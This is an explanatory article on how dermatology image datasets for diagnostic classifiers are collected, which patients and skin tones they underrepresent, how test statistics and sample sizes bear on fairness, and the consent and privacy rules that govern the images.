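# Image datasets for machine-learning diagnosis in dermatology and other fields: how they are collected, what they lack, and how the gaps cause diagnostic error

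## What does a diagnostic image classifier learn from, and how is it judged?

A diagnostic image classifier is a computer program that takes a medical picture and returns a score for each diagnosis on a fixed list. Developers have built classifiers for skin, chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and slides of tissue. Nearly all of them use machine learning, so they learn from examples instead of following written rules for recognising a disease such as melanoma (the skin cancer most likely to kill). The developers collect thousands of pictures, label each one with the diagnosis that a doctor or laboratory gave it, and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its scores match the labels. The pictures and labels together make up the dataset.

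Skin images are mainly of two kinds. A clinical photograph is an ordinary close-up taken with a phone or camera. A dermoscopic image is taken through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifying lens that reduces glare from the skin and shows colours and structures below the surface. Doctors identify melanoma much more accurately with dermoscopy than with the naked eye. One measure of this is the diagnostic odds ratio, a single number for how well an examination separates sick from healthy. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis in which the ratio for melanoma was 15.6 times as high with dermoscopy.

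Neither kind of picture settles a doubtful case, so a doctor cuts out tissue (a biopsy) and a pathologist examines it under a microscope (histopathology). The method used to establish an image's label is called the reference standard, and it can be histopathology, follow-up over time or agreement among experts. Some datasets also record the patient's Fitzpatrick skin type, on a six-step scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Doctors created the scale to describe how skin reacts to sun, and researchers now use it to record skin tone, although it has known weaknesses for that purpose.

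### From pixels to a score

Most classifiers in the medical literature are convolutional neural networks. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) explains to radiologists how they work. A digital picture is a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three values per pixel for a colour picture. The network slides a much smaller grid, called a kernel and typically three by three, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the kernel's numbers by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid, the feature map. Some kernels produce large sums at horizontal edges and others at vertical edges.

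The network then sets negative sums to zero, shrinks the map (usually by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two patch) and passes the result to the next layer, where further kernels combine the earlier features into ones that become complex after many layers. The last layers use weighted sums of all these features to produce one raw number per diagnosis, and a function called softmax converts the raw numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. For example, raw numbers of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become scores of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

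All the skill lies in the values of the kernels and weights, and training sets those values. The network scores a training image, and a loss function measures how far the scores are from the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the score that the labelled diagnosis received: a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, a score of 0.1 a loss of about 2.3. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight *w*, how the loss *L* would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

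*w* ← *w* − α · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, each time on a small batch of images. Because a network has millions of weights to adjust, training it takes many examples.

Medical image datasets are seldom large enough to train a network from scratch. Developers therefore start with a network already trained on everyday photographs, typically the more than one million in ImageNet, and continue training it on their own smaller set. This is called fine-tuning, and it works because detecting edges and textures is useful in any kind of picture.

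Górecki, Tatka and Brusey (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*, describe a more recent shift to vision transformers, which relate every patch of a picture to every other patch, and to foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Pham and colleagues report that one foundation model, PanDerm, was first trained on more than two million skin images from 11 institutions. Developers still adapt such a model to a given diagnosis with a chosen set of cases and still score it against labels.

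### Why the data set the limits

The update rule above uses only an image and its label, not the disease itself. If a label is wrong, training pushes the weights towards the wrong answer. If a background feature happens to occur with a diagnosis, training strengthens the response to that feature, called a shortcut, as readily as the response to the lesion. If the dataset has no pictures of a disease, training does not push the weights towards recognising it.

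Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, trained a network for Korean emergency departments to distinguish hives, shingles and cellulitis (a bacterial infection of the skin). It correctly classified 96 of 100 images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. But its scores for the three conditions must sum to 1, so it would still classify a patient with contact dermatitis or a drug rash as having one of the three, and the test images included no such patients. High scores can also be wrong, as when the network gave an image of shingles a score of 1.00 for hives.

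Public benchmarks have begun to include this problem. The 2019 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs a large open archive of skin images, provided 25,331 dermoscopic images for training. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* (2026), more than half of them show ordinary moles, while some diagnoses have fewer than 300 examples. Of the 8,238 test images, 2,047 belong to an "unknown" category that is absent from the training set.

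A classifier's performance depends on the kind of image it was trained on as well as the diseases those images cover. In *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial classifier trained on 129,487 images, all dermoscopic. They gave it two pictures of each of 350 lesions, one dermoscopic and one close-up. It flagged 88.2% of the malignant lesions on the dermoscopic images and 60.5% on the close-ups. Both sets of images showed the same lesions, so differences between patients cannot explain the gap.

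### Training, validation and test sets

A network with millions of weights can memorise its training images, including their accidental features, and then do badly on new ones. Developers guard against this problem, called overfitting, by dividing their data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, and the validation set to make choices that training does not, such as the learning rate or when to stop. Each choice made on the validation set fits the model a little more closely to those images, so developers should use the test set only once, at the very end.

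Yamashita and colleagues point out that doctors use "validation" to mean checking a finished model, which computer scientists call testing. In both fields, external validation means testing on patients from a source not used in training. Lee and colleagues used 5,400 images from two hospitals for training and 600 from the same hospitals for validation, then tested the finished model on 100 images from a third. They divided the training and validation images by patient, so that no patient appeared in both sets. Otherwise, a model can score well by matching a new picture to an old one of the same person, which is a form of data leakage.

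### Counting the errors

The classifier outputs a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, which is how high the score must be to count as a positive result. Once the threshold is fixed, every case falls into one of four groups. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 skin lesions, of which 20 are melanomas, and uses a classifier that correctly labels 90% of melanomas positive and 80% of benign lesions negative.

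| | Melanoma | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 196 | 214 |
| Cleared | 2 | 784 | 786 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 90% is the sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the test flags, and the 80% is the specificity, the share of benign cases that it clears. A patient who has a result needs the predictive value, the share of positive or negative results that are correct. Only 18 of the 214 flagged lesions are melanomas, so about 8% of positive results are correct. Among the cleared lesions, 784 of 786 are benign, so 99.7% of negative results are correct.

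Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, is nearly useless here. The classifier gets 802 of the 1,000 right, or about 80%, while a rule that called every lesion benign would get 98% right but miss every melanoma.

Predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. In a set of 1,000 lesions of which half are melanomas, 82% of the same classifier's positive results would be right, instead of 8%. This matters in practice because studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly have about 50% diseased cases, mainly to keep the number of patients manageable, as Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) note in *ESR Essentials*, a guide from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics. They give the example of an approved program that looks for unsuspected blood clots in the lungs, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. In a hospital where 3% of scans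 show a clot, 63% of its positive results would be false.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. On the close-up photographs, Vollmer and colleagues lowered it from 0.5 to 0.31, which raised sensitivity from 60.5% to 69.7% and cut specificity from 79.4% to 74.8%. They chose the new value with the Youden index, a formula that gives missed cancers and false alarms equal weight. Klontzas and colleagues advise against using that formula uncritically because the two errors rarely do equal harm, which seems right for melanoma.

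To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the Vollmer study, the AUC was 0.866 on dermoscopic images and 0.780 on close-ups. The AUC is useful for ranking models on the same test images, but it does not show how many cancers a clinic would miss at its chosen threshold, and it changes with the difficulty of the test cases.

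### The 2017 skin cancer study

According to the review *What is AI?*, researchers have been trying to classify skin images by computer for more than 30 years, with limited accuracy for most of that time. *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, a Stanford study by Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), used 129,450 images of 2,032 diseases, whereas earlier datasets typically held fewer than a thousand lesions. The images came from 18 online collections curated by clinicians and from Stanford's own hospital, and only 3,374 were dermoscopic. The team fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet, then compared it with at least 21 dermatologists, who decided from each picture whether to biopsy or treat the lesion or to reassure the patient. The network's AUC was above 0.91 on each of three tasks: distinguishing common skin cancers from benign growths,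 melanoma from moles, and melanoma from moles under dermoscopy. Most of the dermatologists fell below the network's curve, so at some threshold the network would have outperformed them.

The result made skin cancer the showcase for the method. Dermatologists had labelled the images from the online collections, but a biopsy had not necessarily confirmed their diagnoses. The team therefore used only biopsy-proven images for the main comparison, and it called an earlier comparison on the other labels inconclusive. The melanoma test on ordinary photographs had 33 melanomas among 130 images, and the dermoscopic test had 71 among 111. Those proportions are fine for measuring sensitivity and specificity, but they are far higher than the 20 in 1,000 of the example above. Pham and colleagues credit the study with showing that the method was technically feasible, but add that its design could not show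 how the network would perform on lesions left out of training or whether its use would reduce missed cancers.

### What a dataset has to supply

The way these programs learn leads to four requirements. The dataset has to include enough cases of each diagnosis, even the rare ones, or the weights for it never stabilize. The developers need a legal right to use the pictures, which may not include a right to share them. Esteva and colleagues, for example, had permission to train on their images but could not publish the training set. The pictures have to cover the range of skin, diseases and cameras found among the patients the program will serve. The labels have to be correct, because both the training and the test score depend on them.

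Getting all four at once is difficult. Online collections are large, but their labels are often not backed by a biopsy. Requiring a biopsy makes the labels more reliable, but it limits the dataset to lesions that a doctor thought worth cutting out. Lee and colleagues excluded every patient whose diagnosis had not been confirmed by a dermatologist. This made their labels more trustworthy, but it also removed some of the uncertain cases in which an emergency doctor would most want help.

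## Where do the images come from, and who is missing from them?

Medical image datasets are mostly a by-product of care. A doctor photographs a lesion to help one patient, and years later a researcher gathers thousands of such pictures from the hospital's files. The dataset leaves out people who never reached that hospital and lesions that no doctor thought worth photographing. Statisticians call this selection. Requiring a biopsy for every label is another form of selection, applied to lesions that have already passed several other filters.

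### The path of one lesion

Several things have to happen before a photograph of a dark spot on a woman's calf enters a dataset. She has to notice the spot and think it worth showing to a doctor, and she needs one she can reach and afford. That doctor has to find it suspicious enough to refer her to a specialist clinic, where a dermatologist photographs only the one or two lesions that seem unusual. If the spot looks bad enough, the dermatologist cuts it out and a pathologist diagnoses it. Years later, a curator goes through the clinic's archive, removes pictures that are blurred, show a tattoo or have an uncertain pathology report, and puts the rest in the dataset.

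Because the losses at each step multiply, small differences between groups can become large ones. Suppose (the figures are invented) that there are five such steps, and that lesions from one group of patients pass each step 90% of the time and lesions from another group 80% of the time. Then 59% of the first group's lesions reach the dataset and 33% of the second's, so the second group's lesions have little more than half the first's chance of inclusion.

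The early steps do seem to differ between groups. Górecki and colleagues report that people with darker skin often reach a doctor when their melanoma is more advanced, and that in the United States 94% of White patients but 70% of Black patients survive five years. An archive filled by such clinics will tend to hold few early melanomas on dark skin, which are the most important to catch. But part of the shortage would remain even if access were equal, because melanoma is most common in Oceania, North America and Europe, where many people have fair skin and get a lot of sun. An unbiased sample of melanomas would therefore still show mostly light skin.

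### Specialist archives

HAM10000, a common benchmark for skin classifiers, shows how much a dataset depends on the habits of a few clinics. *The HAM10000 dataset* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes a collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images taken over 20 years at two places. One was the Medical University of Vienna, a referral centre for people at high risk of melanoma, many of whom have numerous moles or a family history of the disease. The team scanned its oldest images from film slides. The other was Rosendahl's skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia, where patients typically have severe sun damage. He had kept his images in 122 PowerPoint files, from which the team extracted 36,802 with matching pathology reports before discarding any.

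HAM10000 excludes lesions without pigment and lesions under the nails, on the eyes or on the mucous membranes. It also excludes pictures that showed clothing, jewellery or tattoos, cases in which the pathologist was unsure, and every diagnosis outside seven broad classes. Tschandl and his co-authors estimate that the seven classes cover more than 95% of the pigmented lesions seen at the two sites. Each exclusion makes sense for a benchmark, but together they remove some of the melanomas that doctors most easily miss. Excluding nail lesions also affects people with dark skin more, because melanomas under the nail make up a larger share of their melanomas.

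HAM10000 then became part of the ISIC archive, which also consisted mostly of moles and melanomas (12,893 of its 13,786 dermoscopic images in February 2018). The archive has grown much larger since, mainly through images that hospitals supply for its yearly challenges. Five centres, in Barcelona, Queensland, Vienna, New York and Sydney, supplied 33,126 images for the 2020 challenge (Wen, Khan and colleagues, 2021, *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*). These images came from only 2,056 patients, or about 16 images each.

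MILK10k is a newer collection with images from a wider range of countries. According to *PRISM*, a paper on skin cancer diagnosis that uses the collection, doctors in Austria, Turkey, the United States, North Macedonia and Australia took its 10,480 images during routine care. Each of the 5,240 lesions has one close-up and one dermoscopic image. The mix of cases still reflects which lesions specialists choose to photograph. Moles far outnumber cancers on almost everyone's skin, but only 597 of the 4,192 training lesions that *JI-ADF* (2026) lists are moles, while 2,017 are basal cell carcinomas (the most common skin cancer, which rarely spreads) and 360 are melanomas.

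### Photographing every lesion

The organisers of the ISIC 2024 challenge tried to remove one filter, the doctor's choice of which lesion to photograph. *The SLICE-3D dataset* (Kurtansky, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) describes a booth where 92 cameras photograph all of a patient's exposed skin at once. Software finds the lesions and saves a 15-by-15-millimetre crop around each one wider than 2.5 millimetres. It also saves any lesion that a doctor tags by hand, whatever its size. The crops average 133 pixels across and are about as sharp as a cropped phone picture.

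The resulting set, SLICE-3D, has 401,059 lesions from 1,042 patients, and 393 of the lesions, about one in a thousand, are cancers. In the 21 open datasets that Wen and colleagues examined, the three main skin cancers made up 13.6% of the images, a share about 140 times as high. The comparison is rough, because the patients differ and one figure counts lesions while the other counts images, but it gives some idea of how strongly ordinary clinical photography favours suspicious lesions.

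The patients were still a selected group. All seven clinics treat people at high risk of skin cancer and gave priority to patients who had already had a biopsy or a skin cancer. Only eight of the 1,042 patients were under 20. Because the clinics gathered the pictures retrospectively, nobody could record skin tone.

Li, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label*, summarised the SLICE-3D dataset in a standard format modelled on food labels. They advise against using models trained on it for people with darker skin, or for rare lesions, since it leaves out diagnoses such as Merkel cell carcinoma. Entrants made more than 79,000 submissions to the 2024 challenge, which used SLICE-3D, so gaps in the dataset have carried over into a very large number of models.

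### Atlases, a Brazilian clinic and volunteers

Some images come from hospital archives, but developers have also copied others in bulk from atlases, which are teaching collections that dermatologists publish on the web. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) lists Fitzpatrick17k, with about 16,500 images, as one such compilation. Atlases cover rashes, infections and inherited diseases that the cancer archives leave out. But editors choose pictures that teach well, which favours clear or striking cases over the doubtful ones doctors see in practice.

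Atlases also include very little information about the patient. Wen and colleagues obtained 1,407 skin cancer images from four atlases and found no age, sex, ethnicity or skin type recorded for any of them. Annotators therefore judged the skin types in Fitzpatrick17k from the pictures, and the diagnoses are those printed in the atlases.

PAD-UFES-20, from the Federal University of Espírito Santo in Brazil, contains 2,298 smartphone photographs of lesions from 1,373 people. It is one of the few open datasets from South America and one of the few that record skin type. Most of its patients were still light-skinned, so collecting images outside Europe and North America does not by itself ensure that darker skin is included.

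Google collected images for SCIN, the Skin Condition Image Network, directly from the public rather than through clinics. *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company showed advertisements to American adults who searched on a phone for terms such as "hives on skin". The advertisements invited them to contribute photographs to an open dataset, with their consent to publication. About 657,000 people saw an advertisement, 90,445 clicked on it and 5,749 sent pictures, fewer than one in a hundred of those who saw it. After the team removed spam, duplicates and any image that might show a child, 5,033 contributions with 10,408 images remained.

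Relying on volunteers also skews who is included. About half the contributors gave their age and sex, and of these, two-thirds were women and just over half were under 40. Older people clicked on the advertisement more often, but younger people were more likely to finish. Asian, Hispanic and African-American people each made up a smaller share of contributors than of the population.

The mix of diseases in SCIN is almost the reverse of that in a cancer archive. More than 70% of the contributions show rashes, infections or contact dermatitis, and fewer than 5% show growths of any kind. Of the complaints, 54% had begun within the past week. Long-standing diseases are scarce, probably because people who already have a diagnosis search for treatment and outlook instead of symptoms. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a review, reports that 5.3% of SCIN's images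 show Fitzpatrick type V skin and 0.6% show type VI.

Atlases and photo collections from volunteers both include relatively few very ill patients. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) compares three public collections (SCIN, Fitzpatrick17k and the atlas DermNet) with 5,811 cases that a hospital referred to its dermatologists for advice. A language model graded the severity of each case, and physicians verified the grading. Severe cases made up 18.5% to 19.6% of the public collections and 44.0% of the hospital's. The hospital's cases are no more typical of skin disease in general, but the public collections contain too few severe cases for building a tool for its wards.

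### What a count of the open datasets found

Wen and colleagues made the first systematic count of public image datasets for skin cancer. They searched the medical literature and Google in September 2020, and the literature again a year later, for datasets with pictures of melanoma or either of the two other main skin cancers. They read 584 of 1,897 articles in full. Two reviewers then tried to obtain each dataset and examined its images and accompanying records. They found 21 datasets that anyone could download, with 106,950 images in all.

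More than three-quarters of the images came with the patient's age and sex. Skin type was recorded for 2,236 images (2.1%) and ethnicity for 1,415 (1.3%). Another dataset gave only a summary of skin types across its 200 images, bringing the total with some skin-type information to 2,436. Ten of those images showed type V skin and one showed type VI. None of the images with a known ethnicity came from a person of African, Afro-Caribbean or South Asian background.

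Only 11 of the 106,950 images were recorded as showing dark skin, but nearly 98% had no recorded skin type, so the true number could be higher. A developer who trained on the whole collection therefore could not have checked how the model performed on dark skin. The review also left out datasets without skin cancer images, and it predates SCIN, SLICE-3D and MILK10k.

Fourteen of the 21 datasets named a country of origin, and 11 of these came only from Europe, North America or Oceania. None came from Africa, and Asia had only one small set, from Korea. Wen and colleagues also list eight datasets that researchers can get only with a fee, an agreement or an ethics approval. Those hold at least 63,687 images, of which about 59,800 come from South Korean hospitals. The shortage of East Asian skin images is therefore mainly a shortage of free ones.

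Image datasets in other specialties come from different places. Wen and colleagues found no accessible skin cancer dataset from China, but they cite a review in which a large proportion of public eye image datasets were Chinese. The best-known chest X-ray collections are American, and each comes from a single institution: ChestX-ray14 from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston. Spain and Vietnam have since contributed large sets. The pattern seems to depend on which hospitals had digital archives and permission to share them, and little on where the diseases are common. Developers therefore have to check the origin of the data separately for each kind of image.

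### Three ways to record skin colour

Even curators who want to record skin tone have no good way to do it from a photograph. SCIN asked contributors for their Fitzpatrick type, offering six answers from "Always burns, never tans" to "Never burns, always tans". These answers describe colour poorly, and a rater cannot see from a photograph how skin tans. Dermatologists also estimated the type from SCIN's photographs, and for many images their estimate differed from the contributor's answer. Contributors were less likely to answer the Fitzpatrick question than any other optional question.

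The ten-step Monk scale, devised by the sociologist Ellis Monk, describes colour as people see it and separates dark tones more finely than the Fitzpatrick scale does. Ward and colleagues point out that Monk meant it as a set of colour cards to hold against the skin, but dataset builders apply it to photographs taken in unknown light. Ward's team had one rater in the United States and one in India score the same SCIN images, and the two produced different distributions. Both raters placed fewer than 1.5% of the contributors in the three darkest steps.

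Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, measured this disagreement on photographs of faces. One annotator rated 3,564 people on the Monk scale, and two others independently rated 1,000 of them, 100 from each step, following a ten-page protocol. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 38.8% of the time and came within one step 88% of the time. The scale therefore puts people in roughly the right order, which is enough to compare light skin with dark, but a count for any one step is unreliable. The annotators also had faces to judge from, often in several pictures per person, while a close-up of a rash gives a rater much less information.

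Software can avoid human judgement by calculating colour from the pixels. The usual measure is the individual typology angle, or ITA:

ITA = arctan((*L\** − 50) / *b\**) × 180/π

Here *L\** is lightness on a scale from 0 to 100, *b\** runs from blue to yellow, and a higher angle means lighter skin. If *L\** is 70 and *b\** is 15, the angle is 53 degrees. If the same arm is photographed in dimmer light, so that *L\** falls to 60, the angle drops to 34 degrees although the skin has not changed. The formula also leaves out the red–green axis, which is odd for dermatology because many skin diseases cause redness. Matias and colleagues attribute systematic errors to this omission. ITA works well with a calibrated camera or a colorimeter held to the skin, but hardly any of the archives above had either.

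### Filling in what nobody recorded

Gröger and colleagues tried to infer the missing information. Their project, SkinMap, merged 30 public datasets into one collection of 1,145,893 images. They trained 11 neural networks on these images, some with short captions and some without, and combined the outputs to represent each image as a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. Images that look alike, or that show similar patients and diseases, have similar embeddings. The team then trained simple models to predict skin type, age, sex and origin from the embeddings, using the images for which each was recorded, and applied the models to the rest.

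By this estimate, skin types V and VI account for 5.8% of the images, while types II and III account for 78.8%. The team estimates that types V and VI account for 43.8% of dermatology patients worldwide. Children under 18 account for 3.0% of the images and an estimated 31.2% of patients.

The reliability of the 5.8% depends almost entirely on the accuracy of a model, which inferred the skin type for about 97% of the images. The team scored its models with macro-F1, an average over the categories that falls when a model misses members of a category or wrongly includes others (1 is perfect). The score for the six skin types was 0.57 on held-back images from the same collection, where guessing would give 0.17. It was 0.29 on PAD-UFES-20, a dataset the networks had not been trained on, where guessing would give 0.20. Merging the types into broader groups raised the score on the held-back images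 to 0.75.

Gröger and colleagues reply that most mistakes fall between neighbouring types, but this is less reassuring when the group is small. Suppose types V and VI made up 3% of the images, and a model recognised 80% of those but also wrongly assigned 3% of all other images to them. It would report a share of 5.3%, more than half of it errors. A model that chose the dark types too rarely would underestimate their share.

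The team also notes that the inferred shares closely match those among the images with recorded data, but some agreement was to be expected because the models learned from those same images. Better evidence is that five dermatologists, given 150 cases, agreed with the model more than with one another, though this may reflect how hard they found the task as much as the model's skill.

SLICE-3D supplies 401,059 of the images, or 35% of the collection. These images show only 1,042 people, whose skin tone no clinic recorded. Another 412,038 images come from Derm1M, a set of images collected from educational material on the web. The comparison figure of 43.8% is an estimate that Gröger and colleagues made from studies of outpatient visits, studies of skin type and world population statistics. It describes people who see a dermatologist for any reason, so a set of melanoma images should not be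 expected to match it. The team makes a similar allowance for children, who rarely get skin cancer and whose images are harder to share.

None of this is likely to overturn the main finding. An error large enough to turn 43.8% into 5.8% would have shown up in the tests, and the few skin types that curators recorded also support it. "Well under a tenth" is a fair summary of the 5.8% estimate, which is not reliable to the decimal place.

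The same caution applies to combinations of traits. Gröger and colleagues' list includes PASSION, a set of 4,145 pictures of children's skin disease from Madagascar, Guinea, Malawi and Tanzania, yet they call the group of children with type V or VI skin "effectively empty". PASSION is only about 0.4% of the collection, but it may be the most useful part for eczema or scabies on dark skin.

### New data that repeat the old

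SkinMap also tested whether the gaps were closing as the datasets grew. It measured how much each year's new images differed from all those published earlier.

For each new image they found its nearest neighbours among the older images and took the average distance to them, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings (0 for lists that point in the same direction). The mean over all images released in year *t* is that year's raw novelty, *ν*ₜ. Raw novelty tends to fall as the pool of old images fills up, even if the new ones come from new places, so it needs a baseline. The team drew the same number of images at random from the old pool, measured their distance to the rest of the pool, repeated this 200 times and averaged the results to get *ν*ₜ°. The ratio

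*ν*ₜ / *ν*ₜ°

is about 1 when new images differ from the old ones no more than the old ones differ among themselves. Anything clearly above 1 means that the new images show something the old ones did not.

Between 2017 and 2025 researchers released more than a million images, but novelty stayed close to the baseline in most of those years. Most of the additions were further images of common growths on light skin. The number of different diagnoses kept rising slowly for skin types I and II but stayed near zero for types V and VI. Some diagnoses appeared in only one year, including allergic reactions to plants, with 325 images. The collection has only a few scattered examples of nail diseases.

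The exception was 2024, when novelty jumped because SLICE-3D introduced a new kind of picture. The patients were still adults at high-risk clinics, much like those in earlier ISIC sets. The measure responds to anything that alters an embedding, so it cannot distinguish a new camera from a new population, and it misses differences that the networks never learned to detect. A low score is therefore better evidence than a high one. If a year's images score low even though a new camera alone can raise the score, they probably add little.

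Some datasets resemble each other because they reuse the same images. SkinCAP, for example, appears to be a subset of Fitzpatrick17k. Such overlap can also compromise a test that developers believe is external, because the test may include images the model was trained on.

### How many cancers a fair test needs

Percentages don't show how few cases remain once researchers split them by both skin type and diagnosis. *LesionTABE* (Mexia Diaz, Greenway and Manescu, 2026) counts the malignant images in two of the few datasets that record skin type.

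| Malignant images | I | II | III | IV | V | VI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick17k | 453 | 742 | 456 | 301 | 146 | 60 | 2,158 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 120 | 663 | 272 | 29 | 5 | 1 | 1,090 |

PAD-UFES-20 has six images of malignant lesions on skin types V and VI. A classifier that flagged all six would have a measured sensitivity of 100%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 54% to 100%, so it might still miss four cancers in ten. The six images may also come from fewer than six patients, because the dataset often has more than one picture per person.

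Fitzpatrick17k looks better, with 206 malignant images of skin types V and VI, but developers need most of those for training. Mexia Diaz and colleagues kept 10% of the dataset for their internal test, which leaves about 21 such images for testing.

How many would be enough? To estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the standard formula for the number of cases is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

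Estimating a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 cancers. Each group needs its own 138, because testing on cancers on light skin does not directly measure sensitivity on dark skin. With 21 cancers, the margin is about 13 points.

Suppose a clinic photographs every lesion it sees, and 2% of them are malignant. To find 138 cancers on skin of types V and VI, it has to photograph 138 / 0.02 = 6,900 lesions on such skin. If 5.8% of its lesions come from patients with these skin types, the total is 6,900 / 0.058, or about 119,000 lesions, which is more than the number of images in all 21 datasets that Wen and colleagues reviewed.

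The true number would be higher, because the calculation assumes that lesions are malignant equally often on dark and light skin, and melanoma is rarer on dark skin. If 0.5% of lesions were malignant, the clinic would need about 476,000 lesions. At the SLICE-3D rate of one in a thousand, it would need about 2.4 million. A margin of 5 points in each group also doesn't settle whether two groups differ, because the margin on the difference between them is about 7 points.

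A hospital can collect the 138 cancers in patients with dark skin faster by searching its pathology records. Researchers at Stanford did something close to this for the Diverse Dermatology Images set, which has 656 images with diagnoses confirmed by pathology. But this method again leaves out lesions that were never biopsied. A clinic that keeps photographing every patient who comes in avoids that problem, but with today's mix of patients it would take a very long time to reach 138 cancers.

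## Whose permission is needed to use a patient's images?

A hospital that searches ten years of pathology records for cancers on dark skin will find patients who have since moved away, died or forgotten that they were photographed. It can try to reach them and ask for permission. If that fails, it can persuade an ethics board to waive consent because asking is impracticable, or remove whatever identifies the patients, after which most privacy laws no longer apply. Large archives rely heavily on waivers and de-identification, so many patients probably don't know that their images are used to train classifiers.

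### The American rules

The main US privacy law for hospitals is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Under HIPAA, a hospital can always ask the patient to sign an authorization that describes the intended use. This works badly for archived pictures but well for new ones, as in Google's SCIN project, whose volunteers agreed to publication when they contributed.

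An ethics board (in the US, an institutional review board or IRB) can waive consent. Columbia University's *Waiver or Alteration of the Elements of Consent* lists four conditions from the older federal rules. The research must pose no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm patients' rights or welfare, the study could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the researchers must inform patients afterwards where appropriate. The current rules add a fifth condition, that researchers who want identifiable records must show that they could not practicably use records without identities. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, adopted this fifth condition in its own waiver rule in December 2023. Researchers studying old biopsies can usually show that getting consent is impracticable, but a clinic that plans to photograph next week's patients could ask them for it.

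HIPAA requires neither consent nor a waiver for the use of de-identified records. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* covers the two accepted methods, and the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois described them in detail in *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020). Under "safe harbor", the hospital removes eighteen kinds of identifier, including every date more precise than a year. Under "expert determination", a qualified person concludes that the risk of re-identification is very small and documents the reasoning.

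Hospitals can also share a partly de-identified "limited data set", which may keep dates, towns and postcodes. The recipient must use it for research or a similar purpose and sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients. The hospital must still remove names, fingerprints and full-face photographs. It can therefore share a close-up of a forearm fairly easily, but generally needs the patient's authorization or a board's waiver to share a picture of a whole face. These rules still applied in 2026.

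### Europe and England

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health data, with exceptions, one of which is explicit consent. Others cover public health and scientific research, provided that EU or national law allows the use and sets safeguards. Because national laws differ, a hospital may be allowed to train a model without consent in one country but not in another.

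The GDPR does not cover anonymous data. If a hospital replaces patients' names with codes but keeps the key, the data are still personal data for the hospital, and the GDPR applies. But in September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data may fall outside the law for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone, which helps developers who receive coded images.

The GDPR also covers apps that collect skin pictures directly from the public. According to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026), only 10% of 420 dermatology apps available in Europe stated that they comply with it. An app can comply without saying so, however, and 87% of 38 apps that look for skin cancer published some information on data privacy.

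Since 2018, patients in England have been able to use a national opt-out to stop the health service from using their confidential records for research and planning. The opt-out does not cover anonymised data, so it would not keep a cropped, unnamed picture of a mole out of a training set.

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will give developers a more uniform route to patient data. They will apply to a national body for a permit, which can cover training algorithms for medical devices, and will train their models inside a secure computing environment. Patients will be able to opt out without giving a reason, although a country may override the opt-out for certain public purposes. The rules for reusing data in this way mostly start to apply in March 2029, so in 2026 developers still depended on national law.

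### Why skin is hard to anonymise

All these routes become easier once nobody can tell who is in the picture, but skin images are hard to anonymize. Acne, rosacea and many basal cell carcinomas occur on the face, and cropping the picture to one cheek hides how a rash spreads across the nose and forehead. Police identify people by their tattoos, and a relative may recognize a patient by a ring or a wristband. Phones also write the time, their model and often the GPS position into the image file, where a reviewer looking at the picture won't see them.

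A rare diagnosis can identify a patient even when the picture does not. Suppose a skin disease affects one person in a million, and a hospital serves five million people. About five of them have the disease, and the age and sex recorded in a dataset may well be enough to identify one of the five.

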